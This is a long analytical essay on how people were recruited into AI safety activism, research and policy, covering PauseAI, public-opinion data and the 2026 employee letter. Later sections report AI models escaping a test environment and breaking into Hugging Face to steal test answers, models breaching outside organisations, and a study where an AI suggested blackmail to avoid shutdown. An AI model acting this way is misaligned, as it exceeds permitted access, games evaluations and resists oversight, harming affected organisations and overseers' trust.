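Elmore doubts that dramatic events produce lasting movements without preparation. She told The Inside View that they help most when organisers and a network are already in place. Edward Walsh acknowledged something similar about Three Mile Island.

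### The moratorium group on Slack

A third campaign drew even more clearly on effective altruism. Greg Colbourn had been on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, since 2014, and had founded the EA Hotel, which houses effective altruists in Blackpool, England, while they study or work on projects. He was already arguing for a stop to AI development shortly before the pause letter appeared, and the letter encouraged him.

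Supporters gathered that spring in AGI Moratorium HQ, a Slack group that soon had more than 160 members. They advertised it on the EA Forum. One early invitation link worked only for people with an email address at an effective altruism group in Maastricht, and a reader had to ask for another. A group that recruits on that forum will mostly reach people who have an organisational tie or have at least read about the subject, though records of how each member joined would be better evidence.

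Nik Samoylov's Campaign for AI Safety, which used the same Slack group, tried harder to reach the general public. He tested messages and billboards in surveys and ran a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia, when the campaign had about $2,000 in its account. Samoylov and a few volunteers also wrote a list of demands for policymakers in Australia and the United States. It is unclear whether he had any contact with AI safety before 2023, so he is the only founder discussed here who may have been a stranger to the field.

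### The first protesters

PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. On its page for the event, PauseAI (2023) explained that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing other companies, so the group had a specific target. Volpicelli counted five protesters, while Meindertsma remembered seven.

Besides Meindertsma and Dieleman, they included a robotics student who would not give his name. Meindertsma said that most members had a background in AI safety or worked in tech. This only partly shows how many were strangers to the movement, because a programmer might never have heard of AI safety. The group's server on Discord, a chat platform, had about 140 members at the time.

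Protests in Britain that week were similarly small. Hundreds of people queued to hear OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speak at University College London on 24 May, and a handful protested at the doors (Vincent, 2023, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*). One of the protesters was Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who already studied existential risk. Business Insider reported that students also protested that month at Altman's talk to an Oxford University business society. They held signs urging him to "stop the AGI suicide race", and he came over and debated one of the students.

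Some protesters are hard to assign to a group. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, named Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller at a Pause AI demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London offices. But according to Fortune China (2023), a protester named Stewart said his group was not affiliated with Pause AI, although they shared many aims. Adding up the groups' members could therefore count some people twice.

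Will Petillo joined later and may be the most useful case. He told the podcast Into AI Safety (2025) that he had read Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong ten or fifteen years earlier. He had found the ideas interesting but was not entirely sure they were true. ChatGPT made him think they would matter much sooner. Then he saw a link on Twitter about a protest in California, worried that protests might backfire, and joined the group's Discord server partly to argue.

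Petillo had no background in activism, though his mother had campaigned on the environment, and he doesn't mention a friend bringing him in. He clicked a public link, and anyone could attend the weekly meetings. His route resembles the one Jasper described for strangers, except that Petillo had known the arguments for years.

Petillo's recruitment was also slow. He thinks he joined about six months after PauseAI began, which would be about a year after ChatGPT came out. By then he was tired of developing video games and wanted to do something else. Before moving into advocacy, he built software for testing AI systems and interviewed volunteer researchers. If ChatGPT recruited him, a study that counted new members only in the first three months after its release would have missed him.

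Using the earlier classes, the people whose routes are on record sort roughly as follows:

| Prior contact | People | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal tie | Elmore, Colbourn, Dieleman | Elmore and Colbourn had been in effective altruism for about a decade; Dieleman worked for the Existential Risk Observatory |
| Organisational tie | Futerman | He studied existential risk at Oxford, and may have had personal ties too |
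| Reader | Meindertsma, Petillo | Both had known the arguments for years |
| Stranger | Nobody clearly | |
| Unclear | Samoylov, Stewart, Miller, the robotics student | Their earlier contact is not on record |

None of the six people who can be classified is a stranger. If a third of early activists had been strangers, a random sample of six would still have included none of them about 9% of the time. The sample also isn't random, because journalists and podcast hosts mostly speak to founders and organisers, who probably have the longest history in the field.

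Strangers may be easier to find among those who came later. By the time of Meindertsma's interview with Clearer Thinking, the Discord server had about 800 people, more than five times as many as in May 2023. He still described many of the protesters as software or AI engineers, and said that PauseAI was trying to attract a wider range of people. The protests themselves stayed small. Elmore counted 25 people at her first one, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, and even in early 2026 a London march that PauseAI helped organise drew only about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*

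Petillo later became responsible for welcoming new members, so PauseAI could easily ask each newcomer about their prior contact.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio don't fit any of these classes well. They weren't strangers, because they had known about the arguments for years and had colleagues who took them seriously. Calling them ordinary readers would hide why their changes of mind mattered, since they had helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun in 2019.

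Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer thought so. In other interviews that spring, he said the newest models had made him reconsider how computers compare with brains. Thousands of copies of one model can learn different things and share them almost immediately, which people can't do. Fortune (2023) reported that he left Google to speak more openly about the risks.

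Hinton had heard worries about AI's dangers long before 2023. In 2015 the New Yorker published an exchange in which Bostrom asked him why he kept doing research he expected governments to misuse. Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He already knew that AI could be dangerous, and in 2023 he mainly changed his view of how soon it would surpass people.

Hinton also said publicly that Google had acted very responsibly. This makes it harder to call his change of mind a moral shock, since he seems not to have blamed the company he was leaving very much. The progress of AI alarmed him, and he wanted the freedom to talk about it.

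Bengio had been publicly concerned about the ethics of AI for longer. He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on beneficial AI in 2015, and in 2017 he helped start the Montreal Declaration, which called for more ethical AI. But in *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* (Deckmyn, 2023), an interview for the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, he said that he had not taken the dangers seriously enough. He now thought that AI might be smarter than people within ten years. He had always believed that researchers should try to imitate human intelligence, but now thought this would be a big mistake.

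In March 2023 Bengio signed the pause letter. He wrote shortly afterwards that he would probably not have done so a year earlier, and gave the unexpected acceleration of AI progress as the reason. He has since written about the emotional side of the change. His explanation is fairly direct evidence that the new systems changed what a prominent researcher was willing to do. But he had signed public statements about AI before, so he was already engaged and the letter was an escalation.

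The two men may have mattered more for drawing others into AI safety than as recruits themselves. Participants in the smoke experiment were reassured by calm companions, but after the spring of 2023 anyone looking to AI's leading scientists for reassurance would find that two of the most famous were worried. If Katja Grace's argument about early speakers is right, the two men should have had some effect on younger researchers, who would risk less embarrassment by agreeing with a Turing Award winner.

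Activists used Hinton's and Bengio's names. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* lists both among the people whose warnings appear in connection with PauseAI's website.

The extinction statement was even easier to agree to. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks founded after his doctorate, published it (TIME, *Dan Hendrycks*). Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Altman could sign it more comfortably than the March letter because it did not ask his company to stop anything. The signatures are therefore good evidence that concern had become respectable, but not that the signatories had joined a cause.

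### Research and policy work

Protesters were a small part of AI safety, and many more people worked in research or policy. Growth in research and policy is easier to measure than growth in protest, but it is harder to explain.

Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated the field's size on LessWrong, put it at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew from about 300 to 600 workers, or roughly 26% a year, while policy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500, or roughly 71% a year.

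Two estimates can't show whether growth accelerated after ChatGPT, because the field was already expanding. Before 2023, Elmore's colleagues saw little point in raising extinction risk with politicians. *Timeline of AI safety* records that governments then became more involved, with the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The events of 2023 plausibly affected policy work more than technical research, since they made politicians more willing to listen while many technical problems stayed as hard as before. But policy work also started from a much smaller base, which makes fast growth easier.

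Enrolment in mentored training programmes mostly reflects how many places there are, because a programme can only take as many people as its mentors can supervise. MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, took 60 participants in the summer of 2023 and 63 the following winter, but these similar numbers don't show that interest was flat after GPT-4.

Applications are a better measure of demand, but the total can rise without any change in how many people care. One person may apply to several programmes or reapply after a rejection, and a better advertisement or a shorter form can also bring in more applications. A more useful figure would be the number of first-time applicants each month from at least early 2022, grouped by prior contact with the field.

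### What effective altruists say about their routes

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whose members regularly answer a survey about how they first found the movement. In 2024 the most common answer was a personal contact, at 17.9% of respondents. Another 15.8% named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that treats AI risk as a top priority, and 12.7% named a book, article or blog post.

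Personal ties mattered more for getting involved than for hearing about the movement. When respondents could choose several factors that were important for getting involved, 45% chose personal contact with effective altruists. The share was 60.9% among highly engaged respondents and 26.5% among less engaged ones. This fits Passy and Monsch's suggestion that ties matter most for demanding commitments, although highly engaged people also have more chances to make friends in the movement.

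The share who first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact fell from about 22% in 2022 to 17.9% in 2024. Even if effective altruism were the same thing as AI safety, this would be at most a faint sign that more strangers were arriving after ChatGPT, because 80,000 Hours grew in importance over the same years. About a quarter of the newest members had first heard of effective altruism from it. The researchers also traced 31.2% of all first encounters to active outreach, such as advertisements. Organised promotion explains at least some of the growth in people who came without a personal contact, as McCarthy and Zald would expect.

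The survey is only a proxy for AI safety, for several reasons:

- It covers people who came for global poverty or animal welfare, and asks about their route into effective altruism as a whole.
- It misses people who went straight from ChatGPT to PauseAI without ever joining effective altruism, and they are the most likely strangers.
- The reported sources include websites, books and friends. Someone who tried ChatGPT, became worried and searched for careers advice would probably name 80,000 Hours.
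- The respondents chose to take part, many of them after 80,000 Hours or other groups had sent them to the survey. Leaving out those whom 80,000 Hours had referred lowered its share as a first source from 15.8% to 11.5%.

For these reasons, the survey cannot show whether a wave of strangers joined AI safety in 2023. It is most useful as a warning that people with ties will be very common in any sample from this movement.

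### Money before and after

Funding doesn't easily explain why activism appeared when it did. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT came out. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism and AI safety, and many organisations lost grants they had expected. If recruitment simply followed funding, early 2023 should have been a bad time for new activism.

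The new protest groups started with very little money, and the people in them decided to act before most of their funding arrived. Elmore left her job with a gift from Colbourn that covered two months of expenses, then asked Manifund's donors for $85,000 to cover six months of work.

Money probably mattered more for whether the groups lasted, and much of it came from people with ties to the field. Colbourn reported in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform* that he had given $180,000 to PauseAI's global and American organisations. Elmore has said that the Future of Life Institute also funds both. Someone equally angry, with the same plan but without those ties, might not have known whom to ask for money.

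New jobs are a serious rival explanation for recruitment into research and policy, but they are partly a result of the same events. In late April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became its AI safety institute. Someone who took a job there in 2024 may never have felt a shock, but the job might not have existed without ChatGPT. McCarthy and Zald's account would explain what recruited that person, and Walsh's would plausibly explain why the job existed.

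The most informative applications would be those sent between December 2022 and April 2023, because ChatGPT was already out, FTX's money was gone, and the British government had not yet announced its taskforce. Comparing applications from before and after GPT-4's release on 14 March would help to separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of what followed, but it would not separate GPT-4's effect from the letter's.

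## How much of the public's concern about AI turned into participation?

Only a tiny fraction of the public's concern about AI turned into participation. Americans became more worried about AI quite suddenly in 2023 and then stayed about as worried. Participation was very low that year and has grown slowly since.

### One jump in opinion

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

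| Survey | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points in under eight months, after barely moving in the year before. Pew ran the December 2022 survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release had apparently alarmed few people by then, though most Americans had not yet tried it. GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came before the next survey, so the survey cannot show which of them mattered most.

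Concern then stayed flat for two years while AI systems improved a great deal, which suggests that not every jump in capability alarmed the public. But some people may have become much more worried without changing their answer, because the question does not measure how strongly they feel. The June 2025 survey also came a year before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so it cannot show how the public reacted to them.

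The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, has asked people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that 72% chose laws and regulation in the latest survey, up from 62% in 2023. Two surveys cannot show whether the change was sudden. People can also want laws on AI for the same reason they want laws on food, without being especially afraid of AI.

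Neither question is about extinction. When YouGov asked Americans about it directly in April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But extinction seems to be a low priority. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships.

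### Signatures, members and marchers

No single series covers participation in AI safety, but several counts give an idea of its size.

| Action | Date | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels | May 2023 | 5 to 7 |
| Members of PauseAI's Discord server | May 2023 | about 140 |
| Members of the same server | 2024 | about 800 |
| Signatures on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter | 2023 | more than 30,000 |
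| Signatures on the institute's statement against building superintelligence | from October 2025 | more than 100,000 |
| London march that PauseAI helped organise | early 2026 | about 300 at its peak |
| Pledges to join a planned march on Washington | 2026 | a little over 1,000, by one supporter's count |

The number of people who take part falls steeply as the action becomes more demanding. Signing a statement takes a minute, and people anywhere in the world can do it.

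Most of the growth in protest came after concern had levelled off. PauseAI held its first protest in the spring when opinion was changing, but the London march took place almost three years later, and the Pew figures do not show that many more people had become concerned in the meantime. It is more likely that protest grew later because organisers needed time to build groups that people could join. PauseAI, for example, now has national chapters whose representatives meet regularly. People who were already concerned may also have become more so.

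Letters to legislators are harder to count because most leave no public record. One founder of PauseAI Australia recalls a politician's aide claiming at their first meeting that no constituent had ever raised AI. The founder doubted this, because surveys had found that about four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects, but later concluded that most concerned people don't contact their politicians.

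### The Dutch peace movement

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied the same gap in the Netherlands. They questioned a sample of people before and after the Dutch peace movement's October 1983 demonstration in The Hague against NATO's plan to station cruise missiles in the country. They divided the path to participation into four steps.

| Step | Share of the sample |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed with the movement | 74% |
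| Agreed, and organisers had reached them | 59% |
| Had also decided that they wanted to go | 10% |
| Went | 4% |

The last figure is plausible, since about 550,000 people attended, or just under 4% of the Dutch population.

*Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements, explains that organisers have to persuade people to agree with them, which Klandermans called consensus mobilization, and then get those who agree to do something, which he called action mobilization. The Dutch movement had largely finished persuading people. It had also reached four out of five of its sympathisers, but five out of six of those it reached did not want to go to the demonstration. By contrast, the most common reason free riders near Three Mile Island gave for not taking part was that they knew of no active group.

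### The same calculation for AI

For Britain, there are figures for sympathisers and marchers, but no reliable ones for the steps between sympathising and marching. If the 72% who would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws on it count as sympathisers, they make up about 40 million of Britain's roughly 55 million adults. If 300 people marched in London, about one sympathiser in 130,000 took part, compared with more than one in 20 in the Netherlands.

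The 72% figure greatly overstates how many people agreed with the marchers, because wanting a law is very different from wanting to halt AI development. But even if only 1% of British adults agreed with them, about one in 1,800 of those who agreed took part, roughly a hundredth of the Dutch rate. An error in the crowd estimate would make little difference to a gap this large.

The Dutch demonstration is also a demanding standard for AI safety. It was the largest in the country's history, it followed years of campaigning by churches and political parties, and the government was deciding whether to put the missiles on Dutch soil. A closer comparison would be the Dutch peace movement in its first few years, before it had these allies.

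The Dutch figures give some idea of where people drop out. About 7% of the sympathisers whom Dutch organisers reached went to the demonstration. At the same rate, 300 British marchers would mean that organisers had reached only about 4,400 sympathisers. The British organisers probably reached more than that through the press and social media, in which case many people heard about the march and did not want to go. A survey could check this by asking people who worry about AI whether they had heard of any protest and whether anybody had invited them.

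Britons and other Europeans are reasonably willing to protest. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, reports that between 2002 and 2010 a fairly stable 6% to 7% of people in 16 European countries said they had taken part in a lawful demonstration in the past year. If Britain is typical, a few million British adults demonstrate in an ordinary year, almost none of them about AI.

### What gets a concerned person to take part

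The Dutch sympathisers were most likely to attend the demonstration if they had contact with the movement, knew other people who intended to go, thought it would achieve something, and had no obstacle such as illness or work. *On Movements*, by Tindall, Stoddart and colleagues, summarises the main result as the importance of ties to other participants and of being asked through them. Friends, relatives and neighbours mattered more than an approach from a peace organisation.

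Friends seem to matter even when the action is easy. In a later study, Oegema and Klandermans followed people who intended to sign a petition against the missiles. Within several months, 18.2% had changed their minds, often because the people around them did not support the campaign. Of the rest, 14.8% did not sign, and they tended to have little contact with people who had. So only about 70% of those who intended to sign did. This is some evidence against Passy and Monsch's suggestion that ties matter mainly for risky or demanding activism.

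The reasons people become willing to protest may also differ from the reasons they go. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2025) used surveys from six European countries to compare people who had protested, people who would consider it, and people who would not. Several characteristics distinguished the first two groups from the third but not from each other. A frightening demonstration of AI might therefore make many people willing to protest but do little to get them to a protest. The paper also cites research in which first-time protesters were more likely to have heard about a protest from the mass media, friends or family than from an organisation, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to recruit strangers.

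The belief that protest works is also important. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) conclude in their research review, *The social psychology of protest*, that the more effective people think protest is, the more likely they are to join. The Dutch marchers only needed to think that they could push their government to do more against the arms race, not that they would stop the missiles. But Klandermans points out that people judge a protest's chances partly by how many others they expect to attend, so an expectation of low turnout tends to come true. So a person who hears that the last AI protest in their city drew 25 people has a sensible reason to stay at home.

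Holly Elmore of PauseAI US offered a different explanation on the For Humanity podcast in 2024. She said the group's protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, AI safety is unusual in that the people with the most reason to act are the least inclined to march. Her remark fits the movement's origins among researchers and forum readers. But it is an organiser's impression, and it explains only the absence of insiders, not that of the millions of other people who are worried about AI and have no particular dislike of protests.

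### The maths teacher who wrote to politicians

A maths teacher with no political connections helped found PauseAI Australia after reading about AI risk, mainly on LessWrong, and discussing it privately. In early 2025 the teacher began emailing politicians and sometimes met them. The teacher describes reading and thinking carefully, and doesn't mention a new model, an incident or outrage. The teacher seems to have joined without an obvious shock, but may have had a personal tie to the movement, since one of the private discussions could have been with somebody already active.

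Other movements also have members who recruited themselves. In Kristin Luker's study of the American abortion dispute, most activists for abortion rights had joined because someone recruited them, while opponents of abortion were more likely to have sought out their movement themselves. People evidently don't need a background in activism to do this, but a strong belief probably helps.

The teacher reasoned in the opposite way to Mancur Olson's free rider, who leaves the work to others. The teacher thought that fifty people close to politicians would achieve far more than one outsider, but saw no sign that such people were speaking up. Klandermans cites similar findings by the sociologist Pamela Oliver that long-term activists know others are free riding, but carry on because they think nobody else will do the work.

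The first letter about AI that a politician receives may make a lot of difference, while the tenth person at a march makes little. One volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter, then asked one of the chapter's founders to go instead. Writing a letter may be an easier way for people who dislike protesting to get involved.

The teacher's co-founder, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and felt unsuited to advocacy. New volunteers now get sample emails, and they can take an experienced colleague to their first meeting or have someone else attend for them. McCarthy and Zald would recognise this as an organisation reducing the time and effort that participation takes. The chapter was still working out how to measure its effects, so it is too early to say how many more people take part as a result.

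### Reaching strangers through online creators

Klandermans notes that organisers tend to recruit first among people they know, and that this often brings in as many people as they need. This would help explain why so few of the early AI protesters whose routes into the movement are on record were strangers to the organisers. In 2026 several AI safety groups made a serious attempt to reach far beyond their own circles by paying people who already had large online audiences.

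The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen video creators for eight weeks. They had to devote 60% of their work to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since the previous year, and its website said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored videos by established creators. One video got 1.6 million views and another got 1.8 million, while the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received a combined total of just over 8,000 across 2025 and 2026.

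View counts measure attention, and nobody has published how many viewers went on to join a group or contact a politician. Even a very low rate would matter to a field this small. If one in 10,000 viewers of the first video took a first step, that would be 160 people, more than half the number at the London march. But people who enjoy a science video may well take no further action.

Some AI safety material resembles the shocking leaflets that Jasper and Poulsen studied. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an AI system suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views. He based the change on a detail in the research paper. The new title describes a wrong people can understand at once. Unlike the animal rights leaflets,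 a video may reach millions of people who have no group nearby to join.

Most of the creators in the fellowship were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, so some may have been strangers in the strict sense. But they came in through a funded programme with a brief, which fits McCarthy and Zald better than Jasper. Their paid videos are not good evidence that they joined the cause. Hank Green, whose science channel carried one of the episodes ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe that AI would kill everyone. A better test would be whether the fellows continued to cover AI after the eight weeks.

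The fellows may still reach people whom the movement's existing networks miss. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived most of her adult life in London, said about 70% of her TikTok audience are women and that she has viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora. Most of her videos are about work and jobs, so if her viewers join anything, it may be because they worry about their jobs rather than about extinction.

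### Should AI safety try to recruit the public?

People in AI safety disagree about whether newcomers with other motives would strengthen the movement or take it over. Supporters of a mass movement argue that the public already agrees with much of what they want, and that working only through insiders has produced fragile results. The Trump administration, for example, rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks many specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

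In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that technical arguments about losing control of AI will not attract enough people. Organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and people who joined for those reasons could soon decide what the movement demands. He also thinks that useful policies change too quickly for a mass membership to follow. A campaign that had recruited people to stop AI at GPT-4's level would have been almost unworkable two years later, and members often see a change of goal as a betrayal.

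Some evidence supports the first part of his argument. The maths teacher estimates that about half of those who join PauseAI Australia care much less about extinction than about other risks or complaints. But the chapter's leaders say they keep their message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and newcomers do not seem to have taken over so far. Keeping that focus may be easier for an organisation of volunteers who write individual letters than for one that needs to draw a large crowd.

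Leicht also objects that organised recruitment would make real public concern look manufactured. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes senators did this partly because they thought opposition to the ban was genuine, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed the opposition if campaigners had visibly organised it. Opponents of AI regulation have already begun to describe public concern as manufactured. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology.

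The dates count against Sacks's explanation, at least for the main change in opinion. American concern had jumped by August 2023, well before the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI began paying for creators' videos. The institute's pause letter may have contributed to the jump, but so may the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that speak for particular groups, such as young people, workers or artists. This overlaps with a method Klandermans describes, in which organisers enlist existing networks instead of building new ones. Enlisting a network is easier because people are already committed to their church or union, although the allied organisation may use the campaign for its own ends. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which an experienced organiser founded in 2026, has tried something similar. Its members include a university effective altruism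 group, a student Democratic group and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Most of those union members have probably never met anyone in AI safety, and nobody yet knows how many would come to a meeting if their union asked.

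## Do harmful incidents and local burdens recruit more people than impressive demonstrations?

Edward Walsh's idea of a suddenly imposed grievance suggests that harm should recruit more people than impressive demonstrations, because harm gives people something to complain about and a demonstration usually doesn't. The idea fits well with incidents, in which an AI system causes damage or acts without authorisation, and with local burdens, chiefly data centres proposed near people's homes. Local burdens seem to mobilise people who have no particular interest in AI research, but there is little sign that these people go on to join AI safety. Nobody seems to have counted the recruits from incidents.

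### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. They escaped a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) adds that no OpenAI employee had directed them and that nobody at the company knew about the break-in for several days. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency).

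The five tests applied earlier to AlphaGo and GPT-3 show why such an event might recruit more people than a demonstration, and which tests it still does not fully meet.

| Test | Attack on Hugging Face | Data centre near people's homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected | Yes for most people, though AI safety researchers had warned of something like it | Often, for residents who first hear of it when the plans come out |
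| Widely seen | Yes, through the news | Mostly by people who live nearby |
| Felt as a wrong | Usually, because it was a break-in | Often by neighbours, less by people who want the jobs or tax revenue |
| Attributable to someone | Yes, to OpenAI | Yes, to the developer and the officials who approve it |
| Imposes a cost | On Hugging Face, and on hardly anyone else | Yes: building work, noise, demand for electricity and water |

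The attack was plainly wrong, unlike winning at Go, but people who only read about it had lost nothing. Hugging Face had the best claim to a grievance, yet its chief executive, Clement Delangue, did not draw the conclusion that AI safety campaigners would have liked. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked for radical transparency and $100 million to help Hugging Face's users build defences with AI. His company also emphasized that closed models had refused to help it investigate, while a Chinese model that anyone can download had complied.

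Other companies reacted similarly. Perrigo reports that within a week of the disclosure, dozens of AI companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that people can download and run themselves. Many AI safety advocates consider such models especially dangerous because users can sometimes remove the safeguards, so the attack also mobilised some of these advocates' opponents. South Korea had likewise responded to an earlier shock, AlphaGo, with a plan to invest heavily in AI.

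People also disagreed about whether the attack was alarming, because it did little damage. The Astral Codex Ten post criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for finding this reassuring. It compares him to a patient who learns he has early-stage cancer and is relieved that his first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison works only for someone who already expects AI to become more dangerous, as cancer does. Anyone else could reasonably see the attack as a break-in that a company contained within days.

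The attack also demonstrated the models' skill, since they had found and used a previously unknown flaw. This makes it hard to compare incidents with capability jumps. A person who joined a protest group that week might have been reacting to what the models could do or to OpenAI's failure to control them, and only a careful interview would show which.

Nobody appears to have published figures on whether more people joined AI safety groups, donated, protested or wrote to legislators in the rest of 2026. Michael Trazzi led marches that summer on the headquarters of the major AI companies, to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if all the others did. But there is no attendance figure to compare with earlier marches, and Trazzi was already involved in AI safety. He hosts The Inside View, the podcast on which Holly Elmore described how she came to work on AI safety. The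 organisers of the planned march on Washington have been collecting pledges. If they kept the dates, comparing the weeks before and after 21 July would show whether the disclosure made any difference.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"?

After the attack, participation rose most clearly among people who build AI. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

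James Jasper's claim is about people who know nobody in a movement, but the letter's signatories were colleagues. The letter therefore can't show whether a shock recruits strangers, though it gives some idea of how much colleagues recruit each other.

Most signatures seem to have come through colleagues. Employees had been circulating the petition before it was public, according to *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list, shows 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day. The count had reached 1,224 a day later, and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) put it at 1,300 in late October. If 1,300 was the total by then, nearly nine in ten people signed before or within hours of publication, when the news had little time to recruit anyone. This isn't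 conclusive, because only employees of AI companies could sign, and most of them would have heard about the petition very quickly.

The share of staff who signed varied a great deal between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, includes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures and staff |
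| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of about 10,500 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of about 10,200 |

Anthropic's employees were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, though staff at all three companies learned of the attack at about the same time. If outrage at the attack had been the main reason for signing, one might expect the highest share at OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. OpenAI's staff may have been just as shocked but felt awkward about saying so in public. But Anthropic had published research in June about AI's growing role in building AI, and many people there had worked on AI safety for years, so its employees were more likely to work near someone who was already worried. The LinkedIn figures are rough, but only a very large error in them could account for the whole gap.

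Some signatories had clearly worked on AI safety before, including Victoria Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and now works at Google, and several leaders of alignment teams. Others include a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a network engineer at Meta. Some of these others may never have done anything for AI safety before, in which case the letter recruited them. To properly measure how colleagues influenced signing, a researcher would need to know which teams people worked in and who signed first, and to compare signatories with employees who had the chance to sign and didn't.

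Signing was also easy, and 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list did so anonymously. thezvi's post credits the careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to act now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher who thought deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but who signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. At the other extreme, Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee and later resigned.

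### What prompted the letter?

The timing suggests that the attack prompted the letter, which came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the companies. Sam Altman did not sign the letter, but he called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said in the same interview that the world might have to pace AI development.

But the letter doesn't mention the attack, and several signatories gave other reasons in their personal comments. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had spent three years testing what AI systems can do, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock." Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also traces the momentum to a summer of large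 gains in capability. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, told Nolan that many signatories were probably motivated by a general uneasiness with several causes.

This is some of the best evidence that capability jumps can move people to act, at least people whose job is to follow them closely. Rahtz's comment is useful because he describes his surprise in his own words, but he expresses no outrage, and he was already working on safety-related tests. AlphaGo and GPT-3 appear to have had a similar effect on insiders.

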